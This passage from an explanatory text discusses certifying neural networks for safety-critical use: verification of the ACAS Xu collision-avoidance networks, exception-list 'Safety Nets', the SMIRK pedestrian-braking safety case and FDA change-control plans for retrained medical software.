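The scores take up a lot of memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), reports that the raw output of the optimisation fills hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily thinned table for ACAS Xu would need at least 4 GiB on board, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the scores. In one early prototype, 45 networks totalling less than 3 MB replaced a table of more than 2 GB.

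Comparing a network with the table at every grid point is straightforward, but aircraft are nearly always between grid points. Agreement at two neighbouring points does not determine what the network does between them. To cover that space, researchers turned to formal verification, in which a computer proves a statement about every input in a region.

### A proof with one undecided neuron

The XOR network is small enough to show how such a proof works. Its two inputs can each take any value between 0 and 1, so their sum s lies between 0 and 2. The network computes y = r(s) − 2·r(s − 1). To prove that y never exceeds 1, the solver searches for a counterexample, which would be a pair of inputs that makes y greater than 1.

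1. The first neuron receives s, which is never negative, so r(s) is simply s.
2. The second neuron receives s − 1, which may be negative or positive. The solver has to consider both cases.
3. If the neuron is off, s is at most 1 and y = s. No counterexample exists here.
4. If the neuron is on, s is at least 1 and y = s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which is again at most 1. No counterexample exists here either.

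The two cases cover all possible inputs, so the property holds for all of them, even though there are infinitely many. Each case involves only linear formulas, which the solver can handle with simplex, an efficient standard algorithm.

The proof does not show that the network computes XOR, because the AND network, the OR network and the network that always outputs 0 also never exceed 1. Engineers could add a second property, that y stays below 0.5 when both inputs are at least 0.9. The solver would then find counterexamples for AND and OR, but the network that always outputs 0 would still pass. The proofs rule out a wrong function only if someone has written a property that it violates.

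Verification can take a great deal of computation because each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. With 300 such neurons, there could be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete by showing how to translate any problem from a well-known class of hard logic problems into a network and a property. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems quickly.

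*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes methods that avoid splitting by using bounds. They replace the bent function r with straight lines that lie above and below it. In the XOR network, r(s − 1) is at least 0, which gives y ≤ s. Since s can be 2, this bound is too loose to prove the property. But r(s − 1) is also at least (s − 1)/2, which gives y ≤ s − (s − 1) = 1 and proves the property in one step. Such methods are sound, meaning that any property they report as proved does hold. They are also incomplete, because they may finish without an answer when the lines are too loose. Complete methods always reach an answer given enough time, but they do not scale as well.

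### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a complete method, and applied it to the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu. Each network had five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It scored five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed), and weak and strong turns to the left and right. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

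Reluplex postpones splitting neurons into cases. It treats the number entering a neuron and the number leaving it as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after five repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. The researchers found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons often narrowed these ranges enough to settle all the others.

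They tested ten properties, some on many networks and others on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" meets a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
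| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | Four proved, one counterexample, one without an answer in time |

Overall, the researchers carried out 171 checks, of which 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five without an answer. The slowest proof for a single network took about 50 hours.

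The researchers decided that the 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tended to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder was far away. The property was too strict for these cases. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, because the network disagreed with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) considered the ten properties insufficient for certification, partly because nothing explicitly linked them to the ACAS Xu standard. The properties also concern one advisory at a time, but in flight each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues developed tests of the network and the moving aircraft together, and described them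 as challenging for the tools then available.

Verification tools have improved since 2017, but a 2023 comparison of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, cited by Christensen and colleagues, found none that was both complete and scalable. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type that finds the runway in EASA's landing example. A better solver could help prove that a small change in brightness does not move the predicted runway corner by more than a pixel, but not that the corner is in the right place in every image, because nobody has written that requirement as a formula about pixels.

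### Storing the network's mistakes

For ACAS Xu, the table is the complete specification. Damour and colleagues used it to build a hybrid system, which later researchers call a Safety Net. Before the system enters service, engineers compare the network with the table and store every input for which the network is wrong, together with the correct advisory. In flight, the computer first checks whether the current input is stored, and runs the network only if it isn't. Otherwise, it uses the stored advisory.

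This works even with a poor network. The OR network is wrong on one row of the XOR table, so one exception, (1, 1) → 0, corrects it. The network that always outputs 0 needs two exceptions, and the AND network needs three.

Damour and colleagues wanted the guarantee to cover the space between grid points too. They divided it into boxes with grid points at the corners and tried to prove, for each box, that the network could produce only advisories that the table gives there. DeepPoly, a fast bounding method, took about 15 minutes to run on every box. The solvers Reluplex and Planet then took between 48 and 63 hours, depending on the network, on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided. The system used the table in any box where the proof failed.

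The researchers held both aircraft's speeds constant and considered only encounters without vertical separation, which left 304,000 of the full space's roughly 37 billion boxes to check. If each box took as long to check, covering the full space on the same computer would take more than 600 years, although many computers could share the work.

The DLR researchers replaced the proofs with a complete check of the grid points. They used HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS gives horizontal advisories and has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. VCAS gives vertical advisories and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. For every network, the researchers calculated the advisory at every grid point and stored the mistakes.

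| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average accuracy of the networks alone | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of all exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Accuracy of the combined system on the grid | 100% | 100% |

The networks' accuracy corresponds to about 7,500 exceptions for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS. The VCAS average probably doesn't reflect a typical network. In the preceding experiments, the median share of mistakes for VCAS was at most a tenth of that for HCAS, so a few of the nine networks probably made most of the errors.

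### Correct whatever the weights are

Before building the final systems, Christensen and colleagues compared three activation functions, networks with two to seven hidden layers, and layers of 25 to 200 neurons. ReLU produced fewer exceptions than the other two functions. Three to five hidden layers worked best, and using more than 50 to 100 neurons per layer brought little improvement. Training the networks only to pick the best advisory, instead of reproducing all the scores, also helped. For the smaller VCAS networks, this reduced the median number of exceptions by at least a factor of ten.

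None of these choices affected whether the combined system was correct on the grid. A worse network needed a longer list of exceptions, so the system needed more memory. In most machine learning projects, the architecture also affects how often the product gives wrong answers.

For the same reason, random seeds are much less of a problem. The researchers trained each network five times and kept the best version. The five versions could make different mistakes, but when combined with its own exceptions, each would give the same advisories on the grid. A reviewer can therefore approve the recipe if it includes the complete check after training.

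The researchers also used the same data to train, validate and test the networks. This would normally make the test worthless, but it is acceptable here because the data contain every grid point, so the networks never have to generalise to new ones. They therefore argue that the design meets EASA's LM-04 and LM-10, with a generalisation gap of exactly zero on the grid.

A Safety Net is a stronger safeguard than the monitor in the runway sign classifier because it does not depend on how its network fails, while the monitor helps only if the two networks make different mistakes. Reviewers do have to trust the program that performs the complete check and the code that searches the exceptions. If a bug made the checking program skip one of the eight times in HCAS, for example, some errors would reach the aircraft. But both are conventional programs, with requirements and source code that people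 can read and trace in the usual way.

The method is unsuitable for a network that processes landing camera images, because no table defines the correct outputs. Even for collision avoidance, the certification case is still a proposal. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* bases its argument for ACAS Xu on the draft SAE and EUROCAE standard. That draft covers nothing above level C, but Christensen and colleagues say an incorrect advisory could have catastrophic consequences.

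### Between the grid points

The 100% figure applies only to the grid. When an aircraft is between grid points, the DLR system rounds its position to the nearest one and issues the advisory for that point. The system's behaviour is therefore known everywhere within the range of the grid, but the advisory may be the one specified for a noticeably different encounter. In HCAS, bearings are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift the intruder by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 3,100 feet sideways at a distance of 40,000 feet. The two longest times to closest approach on the grid are 40 and 60 seconds, so rounding can change the time by up to 10 seconds. The grid is much finer at short distances.

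ACAS X interpolates the scores instead, which can give a different result. The scores below are invented examples for two neighbouring grid points, where a higher score is better.

| Advisory | Score at point A | Interpolated score halfway | Score at point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Turn right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Clear of conflict | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Halfway between the points, "clear of conflict" has the best score, although it is not the best advisory at either point. A system that rounds to the nearest point would instead advise a left turn up to the midpoint and a right turn after it. Jeannin and colleagues point out that interpolation in the real ACAS X table can also select an advisory that is not the best at any of the neighboring points.

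The boxes used by Damour and colleagues do not fully solve this problem. When the corners of a box have different advisories, a network passes the check if it gives any of them. In the example, a network that advised a left turn almost all the way to B would pass, while one that advised "clear of conflict" in the middle would fail, even though it agreed with the interpolated table. The table gives only one advisory in 87% of the boxes they examined, so the problem arises in the other 13%.

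Neither study proves that the network agrees with the interpolated table everywhere. The DLR system matches the table exactly at the grid points but rounds between them. The box method covers the space between grid points but uses a looser standard near the boundaries between advisories. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their check to continuous regions for future work.

### A reduced version of the real system

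HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the systems they represent. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. HCAS also covers distances only up to 56,000 feet, compared with about 85,000 in the standard. VCAS allows climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, while ACAS Xa has to handle 10,000.

This makes the comparison with a 4 GiB table too favourable. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points and VCAS about 36.5 million. A plain list that stores the correct advisory for each point in one byte would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets and need no neural network. According to Christensen and colleagues, a more compact format could reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but a plain list with half a byte per point would take about 17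 MiB. The experiment therefore shows how to guarantee correctness, but not that a Safety Net saves memory.

Storing networks with a list of their exceptions might save memory in a larger system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of a full ACAS Xu grid would have about 1.2 billion points. With 40 parts, as in HCAS, a plain list at one byte per point would take 48 GB. If the networks still made mistakes at 0.35% of the points, and each exception took 21 bytes (five coordinates and an advisory), the exceptions would take about 3.5 GB, still far more than the 512 MB in the flight management computer. To fit, the networks would have to be right at about 99.95% of the points, or the engineers would have to store the exceptions more compactly. The researchers describe the study as a demonstration of the method, not an estimate of the size of a certified ACAS X.

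Jeannin and colleagues explain that the real system can also adjust the scores in flight, for example when the aircraft is close to the ground or has to coordinate with another aircraft that carries ACAS X. If the table's best advisory is to descend but the ground is too close, the system has to identify the next best advisory. The DLR networks combined with their exceptions cannot do this, because the networks learned only the best advisory and the exceptions store nothing else.

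### When the table is wrong

A network that matches the table perfectly also reproduces the table's errors. Jeannin and colleagues looked for such errors in a 2015 development version of ACAS Xa. They used a theorem prover and a model of how the aircraft move to work out the conditions under which each advisory would prevent a near collision. They then compared these conditions with the table at its roughly 649 billion grid points, except for a few special cases.

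The table gave an advisory that was not provably safe at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, even though a safe alternative existed. This figure assumes that the pilot takes three seconds to react, and it was 2.4% with an immediate reaction. In one example, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it was descending at the same rate. The two would have passed each other's altitude safely. The table's advisory was "do not climb", so the lower aircraft would have levelled off and come within 67 feet vertically of the intruder about 20 seconds later. The developers traced the problem largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing and began to improve them.

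Many of the other cases may have been false alarms. The model assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line and that the pilot follows the same advisory forever, while the real system can change its advisory a second later. The percentages also apply to a version that the developers later changed. But a Safety Net built from that table would have reproduced the dangerous "do not climb" advisory and still matched its specification 100% of the time. Holloway and Graydon found the same gap in DO-178C, where correct software is safe only if the requirements it implements are safe.

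### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A proof usually treats the network as a formula with exact numbers, but computers round their results. In exact arithmetic, the XOR network's output for inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 is 0.3. In the common double-precision format, it is 0.30000000000000004. A proof that the output never exceeds 0.3 for inputs up to 0.1 and 0.2 would be correct for exact arithmetic, but the running program would exceed that limit.

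An error this small matters only if it changes the advisory, which can happen in ACAS Xu when two advisories have almost the same score. Damour and colleagues found such near-ties to be common at very short distances. Rounding could then change a weak turn into a strong one, or a left turn into a right one. If the table's scores are also nearly equal, the change may do little harm, but a proof that the network would advise a left turn no longer applies to the system on the aircraft.

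The solver can make rounding errors too. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 of the main calculation steps, they measured the accumulated error, and if it exceeded one millionth, they recalculated the current equations from the original ones. They state that this check increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct. They suggest addressing this by repeating the final solution in exact arithmetic or producing a proof that a separate program can check.

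Engineers can also allow for rounding in the property they verify. If they can show that rounding changes each score by less than 0.001, they can use the solver to prove that the best advisory's score is better than every other by at least 0.002. Where the margin is smaller, the system can use the table.

The complete check of a Safety Net has the advantage of running the network's actual code, including the rounding. But the result applies only to the computer that ran it. The DLR researchers used a workstation, and a flight computer might add the numbers in a different order. At a grid point where two scores are almost equal, the network could then give a wrong advisory that is missing from the exceptions. Engineers can prevent this by repeating the check on the flight computer with the final software. The workstation took an average of 20 microseconds per advisory for HCAS and 46 for VCAS,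 so checking every grid point at that rate takes about half an hour. On a computer a hundred times slower, it would take about two days.

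## A pedestrian braking system argued safe by a safety case

Pedestrian braking has no table like the one for collision avoidance, listing every camera image in which a car should brake. Developers in the car industry present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for a neural network that detects pedestrians, along with the code, images and test results. Outsiders can therefore check the argument against the evidence, which does not always match it.

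### The system and its simulated road

SMIRK is an emergency braking system that a group of Swedish companies and research institutes built as a demonstration. It runs only in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator that produces camera images and radar signals. It works in four steps:

1. The radar tracks objects ahead, and conventional software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5, a newer relative of the detector in the runway sign classifier, which draws a box around any pedestrian it detects.
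3. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. Engineers call this an out-of-distribution check.
4. Conventional rules make a sanity check (pedestrians do not fly, for example), and the car brakes at full power.

The operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands upright or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

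The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver can do nothing about it.

### What the car standards cover

The main safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed component or a programming error. It grades the required rigour by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest (aviation's letters run the other way). Avoiding collisions with pedestrians typically requires ASIL D.

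Many of the standard's software methods concern source code, including code inspections and walkthroughs, static analysis, and design rules such as a single exit from each function and no recursion. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that many of these methods assume a program written as step-by-step instructions. Developers can apply them to the code that runs a network but not to its weights. The paper also pointed out that the standard expects a full specification of each software unit, while a training set is necessarily incomplete. It recommended stating the purpose of each method so that developers of networks could achieve it in another way.

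A network can also miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning, with its code running as written and its weights file intact. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Developers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and modify the function if the risk is too high. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.

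ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both ideas to AI in road vehicles. It covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and hardware faults, and gives guidance on AI safety requirements, data set management and the assurance argument. It came too late for SMIRK, whose developers followed SOTIF. RISE, the institute responsible for the system, states on its code page, *SMIRK*, that the safety case covers only the problems that machine learning adds. The developers assume that everything else complies with ISO 26262.

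Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, doubt that the older approach can be patched so easily. They argue that traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, behaviour predictable enough to test, a well-defined operating context and a complete specification. Their main example is emergency braking, where they say no human could react quickly enough to take over. SMIRK's hazard analysis, by contrast, assumes that the driver can react in time if the system misses a pedestrian. An alert driver with four seconds' warning can brake, but the system is most needed when the driver is not looking.

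### Six stages of argument

SOTIF leaves developers to decide what evidence is enough. The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), structures their work into six stages, prescribes 34 documents and other artefacts, and supplies a pattern for the argument at each stage. Developers draw each argument as a diagram in which a claim splits into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence.

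| Stage | Main claim | Evidence for SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The network meets the safety requirements assigned to it in its operational design domain | System description, hazard analysis, description of the domain |
| 2. Requirements | The network's requirements correctly refine those of the vehicle | Formal inspection of the requirements document |
| 3. Data | The data are sufficient for development and testing | Formal inspection of the data specification, a log of how the team generated the images, statistical checks |
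| 4. Learning | The developers chose a suitable model and settings, and the result passes their own tests | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | Tests on 208,884 images by engineers from another company |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets them as part of the car | Simulated driving scenarios, a log of known errors, the out-of-distribution check |

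As with EASA's objectives, only the tests in stages 4 to 6 constrain what the network computes. AMLAS acknowledges that the data can make a safe network possible without guaranteeing one.

### Justifying the data and the settings

The team put each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, and each of five geometric shapes through 20 such scenarios. Four of the figures are men, three are women and one is a child. These proportions roughly match those of pedestrians killed in accidents in Sweden, but with a larger share of women for fairness.

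The team divided the data by pedestrian figure. The network learned from two men and a woman, the developers tested it on another man and woman, and the independent testers used a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. This avoids the problem in the sign classifier, where views of the same sign could appear in both the training and test sets. But as a result, the more than 200,000 verification images show only three people, each always in the same clothes. One data requirement is that the images include every type of pedestrian in the domain. The three sets together meet it, but the training images contain no children or road workers.

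The team justified the architecture and settings in the development log. It chose a version of YOLOv5 with about 7.5 million weights because the developer's published results suggested that this version had the best balance of speed and accuracy, and a trial confirmed that it was feasible. The activation functions, optimiser and loss function are the package's defaults. Their popularity is some reason to trust them, but it does not show how the loss function relates to missed pedestrians or ghost braking, and EASA's LM-02 would require a better explanation.

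The confidence threshold has a clearer justification. YOLOv5 gives each box a score, and SMIRK counts the box as a pedestrian only if the score is above 0.448. A lower threshold would miss fewer people but cause more false detections. The team set the threshold so that false detections occurred in one in 1,000 of the images set aside for choosing settings, the limit in the requirements.

### From a hazard to a measured result

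One requirement shows how the chain works:

1. **Hazard:** SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake.
2. **Vehicle requirement:** SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
3. **Network requirement:** The network identifies pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision is below four seconds.
4. **Measurable requirement:** In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
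5. **Result:** On the verification data, the detector alone missed the pedestrian at least twice in 0.13% of sequences. With the out-of-distribution check added, the figure was 2.3%.

The requirement allows 1%, so the complete system fails it. Borg and colleagues report that it passes because their table of results uses a limit of 3%. They do not explain the difference, which may be a slip in either the requirement or the table. However, they understate the system's accuracy within 80 metres, reporting 94.4% instead of 98.0%, because they divided by all the images, including those without pedestrians.

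The step from the third line to the fourth is also the weakest part of the argument, because "all valid scenarios" does not imply 99%. The team adapted most of its targets from an earlier study of pedestrian detection. Its 93% accuracy target comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then confirmed that SMIRK could reach it. Unlike aviation's failure limits, the 93% is not based on an estimate of how many failures, here missed pedestrians, would be acceptable.

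### The check that rejected a road worker

The out-of-distribution check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs an approximation of it. The team trained it on the same images as the detector, so it should reconstruct images like those better than unfamiliar ones. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the object and does not brake.

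The check reduced the detector's false detections from 0.21% of verification images within 80 metres, twice the permitted rate, to 0.015%. With the check, SMIRK also rejected every cube and pyramid. Most of the remaining false detections were distant children whose boxes did not match their outlines closely enough, and braking for them would have been correct.

However, the check also rejected pedestrians. The table shows the missed images in the verification data.

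| Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the check added |
|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 (0.1%) | 87 (0.1%) |
| Child | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |
| Male road worker | 54 (0.1%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Any pedestrian within 50 m | 165 (0.2%) | 2,927 (3.4%) |
| Any pedestrian from 50 to 80 m | 45 (0.1%) | 45 (0.1%) |
| Any pedestrian beyond 80 m | 4,045 (8.0%) | 4,045 (8.0%) |
| Any pedestrian at the edge of the image | 165 (16.0%) | 226 (21.9%) |

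The detector alone did well at short range. It missed the pedestrian in 165 images within 50 metres. The number of misses at the edge of the image was also 165, so the short-range misses were probably all of people entering or leaving the camera's view. Most of the missed images of the child were from more than 80 metres away, where the child is only a few pixels in size. The team treats that distance as outside the domain, although a pedestrian running towards a car travelling at 70 km/h can be about 94 metres away when the time to collision reaches four seconds.

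The check caused the system to miss the pedestrian in another 2,762 images, all within 50 metres, and 92% of these images showed the road worker. Borg and colleagues label this group "males", but he is the only man in the verification data. Their published log of known errors covers distant children, people at the edge of the image and the check's poor performance at close range, but not the road worker.

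The likely cause is that nobody in the training images wore work clothes. One of SMIRK's requirements is to reject input that "does not resemble the training data", which means treating anything unfamiliar as not a pedestrian. Another is to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. These requirements conflict when a pedestrian wears unfamiliar clothes, and a reviewer could have noticed this by reading them, without access to the weights. Rueß and Burton call a difference between the intended and the specified function a semantic gap, and warn that such gaps reduce confidence that a safety case reflects a system's actual safety.

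Two design decisions could make the problem worse. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in all later images, so a single mistake can prevent it from braking for a pedestrian at all. SMIRK also has no display, so the driver does not find out about the rejection, whereas the crew using the runway sign classifier would see that its output was invalid.

It is unclear how often this would cause an accident. Four of the simulated driving scenarios included the road worker, and SMIRK braked for him at the first opportunity in each. This is reassuring, but four successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

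### Evidence from a simulator

The driving tests ran the whole system in a moving car. The team had defined 2,430 combinations of conditions for scenarios with a pedestrian and selected 25 that together cover every pair of conditions. Another 13 scenarios used geometric shapes. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with small random changes.

SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it always started braking in the first possible image and avoided 23 collisions. The other two scenarios also passed, because the requirement is only to start braking. In one, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. About a second of hard braking should have reduced the speed by several metres per second. The published results include no explanation for why the speed barely changed,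 and the cause may be in the simulation rather than the detector.

SMIRK's safety case makes a claim about how the system performs in a simulator, so a sound argument for it can rest on simulated data. The test images come from the environment in which the system operates, the simulator supplies exact labels, and anyone can repeat a scenario. The developers of the landing camera had none of these advantages. RISE says that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle under any circumstances.

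Extending the argument to real roads would also require the claim that the simulator's images and radar signals are realistic enough, and the published evidence gives several reasons to doubt this. Hardly anything varies between the simulated scenes except the clouds. The scenes contain only what somebody adds, so the network had to tell pedestrians apart only from simple shapes, whereas a real road has dogs, bins and signposts. All the human figures also share one radar signature, and all the shapes share another. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results.

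Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, while they expect the data and deployment stages to change most. New data would mean a new network, which would need its own tests.

### Could the reviewers have rejected the design?

The main design reviews were two Fagan inspections, one of the requirements and one of the data specification. In this formal method, reviewers read a document individually and then discuss it together. Each reviewer used a checklist and read from a particular perspective. After the meeting, the lead authors corrected the document, and the reviewers who had found problems checked the corrections.

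The team also used the individual results to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds ten problems and another finds eight, with four found by both. The second reviewer found 40% of the first one's problems, so they probably found about 40% of all the problems, which puts the total at about 20. Together the two found 14, so about six remain.

During the inspections, the reviewers added two requirements to the design documents, including one to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Nobody seems to have compared the pedestrian requirement with the requirement to reject unfamiliar input, and the published version still contains both.

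It is harder to see how anyone could have rejected the system as a whole. The inspectors came from the organisations that wrote the safety case, and they reviewed documents, not the trained network. The engineers who ran the verification tests had not helped develop the network, but their company was also a project partner. At a final meeting, the paper's first three authors decided that SMIRK had passed the tests of its two main network requirements. The journal's referees were the only outside reviewers, and they could reject only the paper. The project's stated aim was to demonstrate a complete safety case, so if it had decided that SMIRK was not safe enough, the project would have failed at its main task.

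Critics of safety cases, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, consider this a general weakness. People arguing that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against their case. The 3% limit and the unmentioned road worker fit that pattern, although ordinary oversight would also explain them.

Defenders reply that any form of certification can suffer from this bias, and that the remedy is for an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the argument. SMIRK's development included some self-criticism. Tests showed that the out-of-distribution check was unreliable for objects less than 10 metres away, so the team switched it off at that range. The team also published the counts that show the problem with the road worker.

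Such openness would be harder for a commercial product. Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, even for a system that exists only in a simulator. To keep the project going, the team removed most of the information about which partner contributed what.

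## Medical devices: approving a retraining procedure in advance

When SMIRK's developers retrain their pedestrian detector, they get a new network and have to test it again. Makers of medical software have the same problem, and may want to retrain often as hospitals supply new images. In the United States, they can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the retraining procedure in advance. The FDA then authorises networks that have not been trained yet, provided each one passes an agreed test.

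### Design controls

American medical device manufacturers must follow design controls, a set of rules for turning users' needs into a finished product. Caption Health's Caption Interpretation AutoEF shows how these rules apply to a neural network. The software estimates an adult's ejection fraction, the percentage of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves with each beat. One network finds ultrasound clips that show standard views of the heart, and another model estimates the ejection fraction from them. The doctor sees a result such as "59%, ±6%" and decides whether to accept it.

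| Control | What the manufacturer does | Example for AutoEF |
|---|---|---|
| Design inputs | Turns users' needs into requirements | A limit on the difference between the software's estimates and experts' |
| Design outputs | Produces specifications and the product itself | Architecture chart, code, trained weights |
| Design review | Examines the design formally at planned stages | A meeting on the hazard analysis and test results |
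| Verification | Checks that the outputs meet the inputs | A test of whether the software recognises each view |
| Validation | Checks that the product meets users' needs | A comparison with cardiologists' values for 186 patients |
| Change control | Reviews and checks a change before release | New tests after retraining |

"Validation" here has nothing to do with EASA's validation set, which FDA calls tuning data.

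Until 2 February 2026, FDA's design controls were in section 820.30 of its quality system regulation. The revised regulation that took effect that day incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, whose clause 7.3 covers design and development. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar overall. Manufacturers still have to control their designs in much the same way, but documents from before the change cite section 820.30.

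For software like AutoEF, the FDA requires a detailed description of the algorithms, training data and labelling methods, along with performance tests on independent data. As with SMIRK, only the tests constrain what the finished network computes.

### A plan in three parts

A manufacturer generally needs a new marketing submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily have such an effect. According to *AEGIS*, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine learning devices by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation.

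FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in 2019. Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*). FDA published final guidance in December 2024 and a new edition in August 2025, outlined in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The new edition keeps the same three parts (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

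The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will install changes automatically, and whether all hospitals will get the same version.

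The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change.

| Component | What the manufacturer specifies | What it establishes about the new network's function |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Sources, labelling, and how to keep test data away from the developers | Nothing directly, but the test results depend on it |
| Retraining | What may change, what triggers retraining, and reasons for any change of architecture | Nothing directly |
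| Performance evaluation | Test design, measures, statistical methods and acceptance criteria | A limit on measured errors |
| Update procedure | Installation, labelling, notices to users and monitoring | Nothing before release, though monitoring may reveal failures later |

FDA recommends a table that links every planned modification to its methods in all four components. A reviewer can use it to trace a modification such as "train on additional data" to a particular test.

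If a modified device fails its performance evaluation, the manufacturer has to record the failure and withhold the modification. It may test again if it finds a cause of the failure that is unrelated to the plan.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, a retrained clip selector might choose different clips, and the model that estimates the ejection fraction might do worse on them even though its own weights have not changed.

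The plan's categories are broad, but it does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted model replacement, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A manufacturer that departs significantly from its plan will probably need a new submission. If it releases the change without one, FDA can seize the product or seek an injunction.

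A separate 2025 draft guidance covers AI-enabled device software more generally. *From Bench to Bedside* describes the draft's recommendations on quality systems, risk assessment, data management, performance validation and monitoring for changes in the data after release. These recommendations also matter for devices without a change plan, because a hospital's patients and scanners can change while the weights stay the same.

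### What FDA authorised for AutoEF

AutoEF already had clearance when Caption Health applied to add a procedure for future versions. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* records that the company changed nothing else and supplied no new performance tests. FDA was therefore deciding only whether to accept the procedure.

The plan allows four kinds of change: training on more data, adding views of the heart, optimising how the software implements its algorithms, and making them faster. After each change, Caption Health must test the algorithm, the subsystem and the whole system, using expert labels and data from patients outside the training set. The table compares the main published criteria with the original version's results.

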